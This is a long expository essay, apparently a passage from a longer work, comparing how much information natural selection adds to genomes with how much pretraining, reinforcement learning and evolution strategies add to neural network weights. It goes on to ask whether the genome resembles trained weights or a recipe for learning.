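Haldane's calculation assumes that fitter variants always spread at a predictable rate. In a finite population, luck also affects which animals breed, so the shares of variants change partly at random, which is called genetic drift. By a standard approximation, a new variant with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of surviving long enough to become common.

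Drift matters for common variants too. Suppose a variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent makes up half of the gene copies in a population of 10,000 animals. In one generation, selection raises its share by 0.025 percentage points, while drift typically moves it by about 0.35 points in either direction. Selection always acts in the same direction, while the random moves partly cancel, so their cumulative effects become equal after about 200 generations. If the advantage were 100 times smaller, this would take 2 million generations, and drift would have fixed or eliminated the variant long before then. Selection starts to have a noticeable effect when the advantage is about one divided by the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift.

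Fruit of Preterition treats this as a communication problem. The message is the change in a variant's share that selection would produce without luck, and drift is the noise on the line. If V is the variance in (the logarithm of) fitness, the capacity of the channel is approximately

½ ln(1 + NₑV) nats per generation

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With Nₑ = 10,000 and V = 0.04, which means that fitness has a standard deviation of about 20 per cent, the capacity is 4.3 bits.

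That formula is for a single variant. If many variants share the same total variance equally and recombination keeps them independent, the formula gives a total of 116 bits for 100 variants and 283 bits for 10,000. The total never exceeds 289 bits, however many variants there are. Weak selection on many variants adds more information than strong selection on one because strong selection on a single variant mostly repeats information the genome has already gained.

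Hledík and colleagues prove a more general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ kNC

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies:

C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the share of each genotype, w is its fitness relative to the average, and the sum runs over all genotypes. For small differences in fitness, C is about V/(2 ln 2). In the example, with k = 1, the bound comes to 289 bits, the same ceiling that the channel formula approaches.

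The population size appears because forming the next generation requires choosing a parent N times, or 2N times with sexual reproduction. Selection makes each choice slightly less random, and C measures this effect in bits. A larger population requires more choices, so a weak bias has more chances to influence the result.

When selection is very strong, the gain can be as low as the old figure of one bit per unit of C. For example, if one organism in an asexual population of 100 has a better variant and only that organism reproduces, the variant takes over in one generation. C is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so the bound is 664 bits, but the population gains only 6.6 bits because all 100 choices of parent had the same outcome. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of C, though only a little from each variant. In the same population, doubling a new variant's chance of fixation from 1 to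 2 per cent gains about 0.006 bits. Kimura and Worden did not include drift, and Hledík and colleagues give this as the reason those earlier limits were so much tighter.

Peck and Waxman also criticise this measure. When every position interacts with every other, selection changes only about 17 letters and then opposes any further change to the remaining millions. If evolution reliably ended at the same genome, selection could score millions of bits on this measure, even though nearly all the letters were there by chance. The two groups seem to be measuring different things. Selection controls the sequence by holding those letters in place, but the letters contain almost no information about what the environment requires. The bound of Hledík and colleagues is therefore best read as an upper limit on useful design.

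### Keeping what is already there

Selection also has to remove harmful mutations. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in 100 million per generation, according to *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. A human child inherits about 6 billion letters from its parents, so it has around 60 new mutations. Peck and Waxman estimate that changes tend to be harmful in at least 7 per cent of the human genome, which would contain about four of these mutations.

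Yudkowsky's post sums up the deaths selection requires as "one mutation, one death". If all four mutations per birth were harmful and each death removed only one, there would have to be four deaths for every birth. This is impossible, so selection must remove harmful mutations in groups.

*Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* explains how sex makes this possible. If animals carry M harmful mutations on average and mate at random, their totals differ by around √M. If M is 1,000, removing the half of the population with the most harmful mutations lowers the average by about 25, several times what new mutations add. De Vladar and Barton find that selection can maintain about 1/μ positions in the genome without sex and up to 1/μ² with it, where μ is the mutation rate at each position. At the mammalian rate, these are 100 million and 10 million billion positions. The larger number depends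 on the animals with the most mutations reliably being the ones that die, which is rarely the case in nature.

For weak selection, Hledík and colleagues calculate the upkeep from the variation in fitness that it requires. Each unit of C can maintain about

(ln 2)/μ bits if selection is strong, or N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] bits if it is weak

With 100 organisms and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, strong selection maintains about 6,900 bits per unit of C and weak selection about 960,000. The paper has no general proof that these are the limits, but it tests the weak case in a simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining genes, where each good variant raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection maintained 88 bits with C at 0.0012, close to the formula's prediction. The advantage shrank when selection was strong, because chance associations between genes interfered. Without recombination, less information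 survived at any given C.

The simulation also undermines Worden's argument that a count of good positions seems to express very little information because it has few possible values. In the simulation the count had 1,001 possible values, which would take only about 10 bits to tell apart if they were equally likely. But high counts are extremely rare among random genomes, so keeping the population at a high count takes much more than 10 bits of selection.

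Large differences in fitness need not mean rapid progress, because selection may only be maintaining information the genome already has. When Hledík and colleagues simulated a population adapting to constant conditions, it eventually stopped gaining information, but C stayed above zero because selection was still removing new mutations. Biologists generally think that most selection in nature is of this kind, so selection can add less new information per generation than any of these limits allows.

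### The human lineage

If the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, 260,000 generations have passed since. Over that many generations, the limits give very different totals for the information selection could have added.

| Limit | Assumptions | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura | The population doubles and half die | 1 | 32 kilobytes |
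| Worden | Eight offspring per pair | 2 | 65 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues | Nₑ = 10,000, C = 0.03, k = 2 | 600 | 20 megabytes |
| MacKay | √G, where G is the raw capacity of the genome | 77,000 | 2.5 gigabytes |

At MacKay's rate of √G bits per generation, selection would add more than three times the genome's 750-megabyte capacity over 260,000 generations, which is impossible. The genome would need a capacity of at least 68 billion bits, about 11 times what it has, to sustain that rate for that long.

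Kimura's estimate of 32 kilobytes may be too high, even on his own assumptions. If every change begins as a single new copy among 20,000, each one uses 14.3 bits of that budget, which allows about 18,000 changes. At two bits of storage each, those changes would fill only 4.5 kilobytes.

The 20 megabytes are also an upper limit. Hledík and colleagues used the same values to show that selection could in principle fill a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations, but they think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier progress. Still, their bound is 600 times Kimura's, so we cannot simply assume one bit per generation when arguing that evolution had a narrow bottleneck. Even the genome's full capacity is small compared with the number of connections in a human brain.

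Worden uses his limit to argue that human intelligence needed very little new brain design. He allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations of animal evolution, which gives at most 10 million bits. The rapid growth of the human brain took about 2 million years, less than 1 per cent of that history. He infers that humans share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates, and that language must have reused existing abilities.

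This may be true, but the limit does not prove it. Worden calculates that selection could have put at most ten million bits into animal brains, and the actual amount may be far smaller. The human share of the design would then be larger than the human share of the time. Under the bound of Hledík and colleagues, a tenth of the bandwidth over those 2 million years would be almost 5 million bits, about half of Worden's limit for the whole history of animal brains.

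## How much information does a gradient update carry?

Each gradient update corrects every weight in a model directly, but the corrections overlap so heavily that an update may carry only one bit for every few hundred thousand weights it changes. This weakens a common objection to comparing evolution with training, which is that gradient descent carries far more information than selection. A model with 100 billion weights receives 100 billion corrections at a time, while the human lineage gained at most a few hundred bits per generation on the more generous estimates. In reinforcement learning from pass-or-fail rewards, an update carries about as much information as that upper limit.

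### How each weight gets its own correction

Backpropagation goes through the network twice. The forward pass computes the output and the loss. The backward pass goes from the loss back through each layer, computing how sensitive the loss is to each intermediate number. A weight multiplies one input and adds the result to one output, so its gradient is that input times the sensitivity of the loss to that output.

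Suppose an output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights are 1 and the inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, so y is 2.5. If the target is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the sensitivity of the loss to y is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The gradient is 2 × (−0.5) = −1 for w₁ and 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 for w₂, so gradient descent raises w₁ four times as much as w₂. Multiplying −0.5 by each weight gives the sensitivity of the loss to each input, which backpropagation uses to compute the gradients for the previous layer's weights.

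According to *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a layer with N inputs and N outputs needs N² multiplications in the forward pass and 2N² in the backward pass. Computing exact corrections for all the weights therefore makes a training step take only about three times as much computation as running the model. Natural selection has no similarly efficient way to separate the effects of individual mutations. If an animal has one helpful and one harmful mutation, its number of offspring counts equally for both, and it takes many animals with different combinations to tell the two apart.

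In the example, though, the same error of −0.5 sets both corrections, so they are not independent. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but their corrections for one token (a word or part of a word) all follow from 8,192 numbers. Anyone who has the training text and the current weights can recompute the whole gradient, so even those 8,192 numbers add no information to the text and weights. The only new information in a token is which token it was. If the model had given that token a probability of one quarter, it carries 2 bits, even if a trillion weights change in response.

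### Measuring what a model has absorbed

A better measure uses the loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes an estimate of how much structure a model has extracted from its data:

information absorbed = Σ (running loss − final loss)

The sum covers every token in the training data. The running loss is the model's loss on a token just before training on it, so the model cannot have memorised the answer.

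The formula comes from a way of sending data. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender compresses the first batch using the model's predictions, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that batch. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their models on it, then repeat this for each later batch. At the end, the receiver has the data and a trained model, and the total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses on each batch as it was sent. A receiver who already had the trained model would have needed only as many bits per token as the final loss. The difference is the number of bits used to transmit the model.

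Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights that trains on a trillion tokens and ends with a loss of 2.5 bits per token.

| Stretch of training | Average running loss | Excess over final loss | Information absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 billion tokens | 5.0 bits | 2.5 bits | 25 billion bits |
| Next 90 billion | 3.2 bits | 0.7 bits | 63 billion bits |
| Last 900 billion | 2.7 bits | 0.2 bits | 180 billion bits |

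The total is 268 billion bits (about 34 gigabytes), or 0.27 bits per token. If each update uses a million tokens, the early updates add 2.5 million bits each and the late ones add 200,000. The average update adds 268,000 bits, or one bit for every 370,000 weights it changes.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* presents this as a crude estimate. For example, a badly tuned run that takes longer to reach the same final loss gets a higher total without having learned more. Still, the measure seems to track something useful. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) applied it to synthetic data from 26 computer programs. Models that first trained on data with more absorbable information later predicted real text better (the rank correlation with their error was −0.64). Their final loss on the synthetic data did not predict how well they did this. The measure was worse at ranking programs from the same search.

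### How much a weight can store

The storage capacity of the weights sets another limit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025, *How much do language models memorize?*) measured it by training models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. If a string takes 1,000 bits to write down but only 400 with the trained model's help, the model has memorised 600 bits of it. The researchers enlarged the dataset until the total memorised stopped rising, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits held no retrievable information.

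Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, from synthetic facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found a lower bound of 2 bits per weight for a small add-on to an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in a random-data experiment modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. The capacity evidently depends on the architecture and the training, but all these figures are far below the 16 or 32 bits a computer uses to store a weight.

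Estimates of how much information training transfers depend on the assumed capacity per weight. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data, and calculates a capacity of 3 bits per token, which implies about 30 bits per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, the capacity would be 0.36 bits per token.

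Many models have far less capacity than that. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per token. Thinking Machines Lab puts the typical loss at around 1 bit per token, so the text contains roughly 500 times more information than the model can keep. The model needs regularities to predict new text, and much of this information is detail that would not help. *Requential Coding* (2026) finds that text contains more learnable structure than images do, and that random strings contain very little despite having the most bits.

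### One bit per attempt

The figures so far are for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and gets feedback on every token. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a program or a person scores the result. For a maths problem, the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then get a single score, 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.

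Thinking Machines Lab argues that the most common method, policy-gradient learning, gains at most about one bit from such an attempt. The update is a product of two things:

update = (direction that makes this attempt more likely) × (advantage)

The direction has one number for every weight, but the model's own text determines those numbers. Only the advantage, a single number for how much better the attempt scored than usual, depends on the reward. Multiplying it by the direction, which is already known, cannot add information about what the reward favours. If the advantage can take B values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits of that information, which is one bit for pass or fail.

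Backpropagation changes just as many weights here as in pretraining. This is the clearest evidence that the number of weights changed is a poor measure of how much the model learned.

One bit is also the best case, because it requires an even chance of success. If the model solves 1 per cent of the problems, the result of an attempt carries 0.08 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, the result carries none. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, makes this point with a simple identity:

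bits per unit of computation = attempts per unit of computation × bits per attempt

Reinforcement learning does badly on both terms because each attempt requires the model to generate a long text, and for most of training the result is too predictable for the model to learn much from it.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the argument with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A language model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so at one bit per attempt it could gain at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest possible add-on, with 3 million weights, worked as well as training the full model. In supervised learning, where the model gets feedback on every token, small add-ons fell behind as they ran out of capacity. This difference follows from the argument, but the test cannot confirm the one-bit limit, because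 at 2 bits per weight the add-on could have stored almost 20 times the 320,000 bits.

This limit applies to policy-gradient learning specifically. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that a system could gain much more if it also learned to predict what it observes during an attempt. The company estimates that policy-gradient learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than pretraining, but this compares how much information rewards and text offer, and a model does not keep everything that text offers. The model with 8 billion weights keeps an average of at most 0.002 bits per token over its pretraining. Reinforcement learning would supply the same amount per token if every attempt were 500 tokens long and carried a full bit.

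*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines how such a weak signal has improved language models so much. Part of the answer may be that choosing among existing abilities takes few bits. Picking one of a million approaches to a problem takes only about 20 bits, provided the model can already carry them all out.

### Estimating a slope by trial and error

Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms from the 1960s and 1970s, can train neural networks by trying variants, as selection does. The program makes N copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them. It then updates the original model with a weighted average of the noise:

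change in weights = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations that copy's score was above or below the group average, and α sets the step size. The sum is a covariance between score and weights, like the covariance between fitness and a trait in the Price equation. In this respect the method is closer to natural selection than backpropagation is.

The difficulty, as in the mutation experiments of Whitelam and colleagues, is that a random change is mostly sideways. With 7 billion weights, only about one part in 84,000 of its length typically lies along the gradient. Averaging over many copies helps, but slowly. For a model with d weights, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate the best case, in which the loss surface is a straight slope:

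useful movement = α; sideways movement = α√((d − 1)/N)

The two are equal only when there are about as many copies as weights. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives the same dependence for a single table of m × n weights, where the variance of the estimate grows with mn + 1. Backpropagation gets the exact gradient for a batch using about as much compute as three trials, while a good estimate from random noise would take billions of trials for a large model.

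This is a shortage of information about the slope, not about the world. All the copies can be scored on the same text. Developers know the formula of their network, so backpropagation can calculate how each weight affects the loss without any trials. Natural selection has no such formula for an animal, so information about both which traits the environment favors and which genes affect those traits has to come from births and deaths.

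### Evolution strategies on language models

Random variation has fine-tuned language models with billions of weights, although this arithmetic suggests that it could not train models that large. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to adapt seven finished models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used 30 copies per update. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), researchers had long assumed that the method needed thousands, even for much smaller networks.

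Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 to 21 points for two standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same number of scored answers. One model with 7 billion weights went from 31 to 67 per cent, while reinforcement learning reached 55 at best. The researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same settings for all the evolutionary runs, so the comparison did not favour their own method. They tested only one kind of puzzle, though. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on harder problems, with a model of 14 billion weights going from 13 to 30 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition. It also reports that evolution strategies were about as good as reinforcement learning on models from the same family as some of Qiu's.

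Dailey and colleagues explain how 30 copies can be enough. By their formula, a model with 7 billion weights moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit in the useful direction. The sideways movement does little harm because the loss barely changes in most directions. In their model of a curved loss surface, the expected gain from an update has roughly the form

gain ≈ A − B/N

With N copies, the gain from an update is A − B/N, where A is the benefit of moving along the gradient and B is the damage from moving sideways with a single copy. If A is 1 and B is 3, one copy makes the model worse, 30 copies give a gain of 0.9, and 300 give 0.99. Going from 30 to 300 copies makes the estimate of the gradient much more accurate but hardly improves the result. In the paper's experiments on Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 copies.

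They also found that for much of the training, all 30 altered copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The noise was large enough to damage every copy, but some were damaged less than others, and those differences indicated how to change the original. With smaller noise, some copies did better than the original, but progress was slower because random fluctuations in the scores hid the effect of each change. An asexual lineage could not learn this way because its next generation descends from the altered individuals and inherits the damage, whereas the program discards the copies and changes the original by a much smaller net step.

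The number of copies needed also depends on how much information each score carries. Some researchers succeeded with a single copy when they scored the model on the probability it gave to the correct answer, while pass-or-fail scores often seemed to need about 30. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute most of this gap to the reward and how the program rescales it. With pass-or-fail scoring, two copies often get the same score, and comparing them then provides no information. Cho and Han left out the usual rescaling and improved already capable models with only two copies.

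So a narrow channel can usefully adjust billions of weights, which refutes the simplest form of the bandwidth argument. But evolution strategies are usually compared with reinforcement learning, which also has a narrow channel. The models had also already learned from trillions of tokens by gradient descent. Fine-tuning them successfully shows that a few bits can redirect existing abilities, but it does not show whether so few bits could have built those abilities.

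Sarkar and colleagues tried the harder test of training a small language model from scratch this way, with between 2 and 1,048,576 altered copies per update. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per character of text, against 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. A population of two did much worse. The backpropagation network had a different architecture and was trained with plain SGD, which is a weak baseline for a language model. The result still shows that enough trials can make up for the missing gradient without any extra data, though the run with the largest population used about 180 times as much computing time as the backpropagation run.

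### Selection and training on the same scale

These figures allow a rough comparison with selection. The row for natural selection uses Hledík and colleagues' bound for the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees. The reinforcement-learning row describes the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, which made 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. The last row is for the Sudoku experiment, on the assumption that each of the 800 answers behind a copy's score was either right or wrong.

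| Process | Bits per step | Bits per unit of data | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 600 per generation | 0.06 per animal | 20 megabytes |
| Pretraining, hypothetical run | 268,000 per update | 0.27 per token | 34 gigabytes |
| Pretraining, 8 billion weights | 1,900 per update | 0.002 per token | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Reinforcement learning | 512 per update | 1 per attempt | 0.7 megabytes |
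| Evolution strategies | 290 per update | 9.6 per copy | 18 kilobytes |

All rows except the hypothetical run are upper limits. The bits also measure different things: control over DNA letters for selection, better prediction or storage for pretraining, and knowledge of what the reward favours for the other two. A twofold difference between rows is therefore meaningless, but a thousandfold difference is probably meaningful.

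Bits per step is the least useful column. Both pretraining rows assume a million tokens per update, and doubling that number would roughly double the figure without the model learning any more overall. The bound on selection likewise grows with population size.

The amount of information per unit of data depends on what counts as a unit. An animal's life and an attempt at a maths problem both contain a long series of events that ends in one small piece of feedback, whereas each token gives feedback immediately. Pretraining processes trillions of tokens, so even 0.002 bits from each adds up to far more than selection could have added to the human genome since the split.

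The limit for a whole pretraining run is 180 to 1,700 times the bound on recent human evolution. The gap is smaller if we count all of evolution. The human genome can hold at most 750 megabytes, about a fifth of the limit for the model with 8 billion weights, although selection has probably filled only a small part of that space. R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, has limits below the corresponding bounds for human ancestors, both per update and over the whole run. The bandwidth objection to the training-run mapping therefore applies to pretraining, but only weakly to a comparison between selection and reinforcement learning.

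## Does the genome correspond to a model's weights or to the recipe for training it?

The human genome is more like a recipe for building and training a brain than like the weights of a trained network. The usual argument for this, which is also the main argument for the outer-loop mapping, starts from the genome's size:

1. The genome holds far fewer bits than a list of the brain's connections would need.
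2. So it cannot list the connections.
3. So it must specify a procedure by which a brain grows and then learns.
4. So evolution searched over learning procedures, as developers do when they try out architectures and training settings, and not over finished minds.

Human DNA cannot list the brain's connections, but that doesn't mean the brain must learn what it knows, because short instructions can also produce a circuit that works from birth.

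### Counting connections

The best-known version of the calculation comes from a neuroscientist, Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A list of every connection's target would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

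or about 460 terabytes, before recording how strong each connection is. The genome's capacity of 6 billion bits is too small by a factor of about 600,000, even if every letter described wiring.

The genome of a small enough animal has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which of them connect to which needs 302², or about 91,000 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the capacity of the worm's genome as about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain also have largely the same wiring. A worm's genome could therefore correspond to a network's weights almost literally, so the argument that the genome is too small to hold the weights applies only to animals with large brains.

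The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is also the information needed to specify an arbitrary wiring diagram, and real brains are not wired arbitrarily. The same problem arises in Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which compares a genome of under 1 gigabyte with more than 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and concludes that people learn almost everything they know during their lives. After a reader objected, Byrnes added that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He thinks his conclusion holds even on very conservative assumptions, but he gives no revised estimate.

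The size of the human genome is not a fixed limit. Zador points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large. A human genome of that size would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, but it could hold far more detailed instructions. He suspects that a small genome is an advantage because it forces evolution toward wiring rules that work in many circumstances. He calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

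### Rules that need no learning

Two of Zador's examples show where the size argument goes wrong. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, and it produces a fixed circuit. Another short rule, to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best, requires a great deal of learning. Both would fit easily into a genome, so we cannot infer from the genome's size which kind of rule it contains.

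Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

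Selection can favour behaviour that is mostly in place at birth. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If their adult abilities are equal, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the month and it can breed sooner. Selection favours learning when it leads to better adult performance, for example when fruit grows in different places in each generation.

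Most abilities seem to combine the two. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest, so the ability to make such maps is innate, but the rats have to learn each map's content.

Zador draws on these examples to argue that a network starting from random weights has to get from its training data both what an animal inherits and what an animal learns. He therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the term for training on labelled examples. On this view, a training run corresponds to evolution and a lifetime together, so the training-run mapping and the outer-loop mapping are both incomplete.

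### Instincts and knowledge

Byrnes disagrees about how much learning contributes. In his "genome = code" table, a lifetime corresponds to a training run. This comparison works best if a newborn, like an untrained network, starts with no knowledge. He accepts that animals are born with impressive instincts but says they are born without knowledge, by which he means a web of connected concepts that supports prediction and planning. Innate biases may make some patterns easier to learn, and he compares them to the architecture of an image-recognition network, which makes local patterns easier to find but does not supply them.

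Under Byrnes's definition, a spider that hunts at birth has an instinct but no knowledge, so Zador's examples do not contradict his claim. They do limit what follows from it. If instincts control much of what an animal does, selection has shaped its behaviour fairly directly, even if the animal learns all its concepts.

The same disagreement came up in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), which asks why people compare the two processes. Natural selection produced the brain's architecture, its starting state and its rules for changing synapses. Gradient descent is itself a rule for changing weights, so it seems to correspond to something selection produced. CuriousApe11 adds that the brain's learning rule could be very complex even though selection is simple. Selection's success is therefore weak evidence that simple gradient descent is enough for intelligence.

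Byrnes agreed, but noted that another school of thought gives within-lifetime learning a smaller role, and named the psychologist Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as examples. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to this school, and that some of their disagreements with him about AI come from this. If he is right, the dispute over mappings is partly about human psychology. The more specialised machinery a mind has at birth, the more its genome resembles trained weights, and the better evolution serves as a precedent for a training run.

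### Fitting a network into a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small genome can encode a working skill. They used a larger neural network to perform a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a smaller one to serve as its genome. Each neuron in the larger network had a label made of ones and zeros, roughly like a set of molecular tags on a cell. The genome network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced all the weights of the larger network.

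To find a good genome, the researchers started with random weights and trained the larger network briefly on its task. They then trained the genome network to approximate the resulting weights, and replaced the larger network's weights with this approximation. For the digits, they repeated the cycle 500 times, using 10,000 images each time. Finally, they tested the network that the genome produced, before any further training.

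| Task | Compression | Score before learning | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3,500-fold | Close to trained level | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 4.9-fold | Close to trained level | – |

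Random guessing would score 10 per cent on both the digits and the photographs. When the researchers shuffled a digit network's weights, its accuracy fell to that level, so the genome had encoded how the weights were arranged and not just their typical sizes.

The smallest digit genome had only 613 numbers, while the network it produced had 636,010. The genome still encoded most of the skill, which is a direct counterexample to the argument that a network must learn if its genome is too small to list its connections.

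It is less clear whether this extends to a human brain. Compressing the list of the brain's connections 3,500-fold would still leave about 130 gigabytes, roughly 175 times the genome's capacity. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further, because the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But their compression ratios partly reflect waste in the original networks. They note that developers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

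The method also differs from natural selection because each round of learning changes the genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, and the researchers concede that it is unrealistic. They argue that the overall result still resembles Darwinian evolution because of the Baldwin effect, in which selection can gradually make a useful skill innate if animals that learn it quickly leave more offspring. But gradient descent did all the searching in these experiments, so they show that small genomes can encode skills, not that selection could find such genomes.

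Compression had benefits beyond saving space. Without it, the simulated runner often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned high scores but worked badly when the researchers increased gravity by half. Runners produced by a genome moved normally and adapted faster. In another test, a genome trained on photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the original weights did, while using 92 times fewer values. But a genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on clothing images.

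The researchers were surprised that compression did not speed up learning on the original photographs. The networks started at a higher score and then improved along the same curve as untrained networks. The genome had stored a result of learning, much as trained weights do, without providing a better way to learn.

### Selecting for the ability to learn

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, which first appeared in May 2025, reports almost the opposite result. Starting weights evolved according to how well each network performed after a brief period of gradient descent. Inheritance was Darwinian, because the best three networks supplied the next generation with their starting weights, slightly and randomly changed, rather than the weights they had learned.

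On a pole-balancing task, 2,000 generations of this process produced no visible skill. The evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 time steps and an untrained one for about 7, while networks trained by gradient descent alone or by selection alone reached the maximum of 1,000. Yet the evolved network's choices between left and right agreed with those of the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

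The effect on learning was much clearer in a task about the attributes of plants and animals, such as the fact that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations, the starting weights got no better at the task, and sometimes got worse. But a network with the last generation's starting weights needed 148 passes through the data to learn it, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved. Networks that had not evolved first separated plants from animals and then made finer distinctions, whereas the evolved ones separated all the categories at once.

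So a genome made entirely of weights can work as a recipe for learning. This study selected for performance after learning and got faster learning without innate skill, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues optimised performance before learning and got innate skill without faster learning. Whether a genome resembles trained weights or a training recipe therefore depends on when fitness is measured as well as on the genome's size.

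Weaknesses in the study make that conclusion less certain. eLife published it in 2026 with reviews and an assessment that calls the work useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer considers it implausible for an animal to inherit a whole set of network weights, which would bypass the genomic bottleneck. The reviewer also asks how much selection contributed to the results, and wants a comparison with networks that simply alternate brief training with random noise. The reviewer adds that evolution would have prepared a brain for many tasks, whereas each of these networks evolved for one.

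A comparison without any selection seems especially important, because selection may have done little more than let the weights grow. The starting weights in the plant-and-animal task lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would typically move a weight by about 0.63, far outside its original range. Larger starting weights can speed up learning by themselves. Shuvaev and colleagues saw something similar when their shuffled digit network started at chance but then learned much faster than usual.

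Another reviewer suggests a related explanation, that the 4,000 generations pushed the network's internal responses to different items apart. Later training would then have been easier, with no need to learn broad categories first. This reviewer also doubts that the method is new. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan studied the evolution of starting weights in 1987, and later work combined a genetic algorithm with gradient descent in much the same way. The results probably depend heavily on how long each network trains per generation, which the study did not vary. The researchers have not revised the study in response to the reviews.

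### Starting weights and learning rules together

A genome can specify both where learning starts and how it proceeds. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, works out what selection would do in that case. He imagines young birds that must recognise a series of predators, where each failure carries a probability ε of death. A bird that fails k times survives with probability

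(1 − ε)ᵏ

If ε is 1 per cent, a slow learner with 40 failures has a 67 per cent chance of surviving, and a fast learner with 10 failures has a 90 per cent chance, even if both end up equally skilled. Fitness therefore depends on the whole course of learning:

ln F = Σ L(θₙ)

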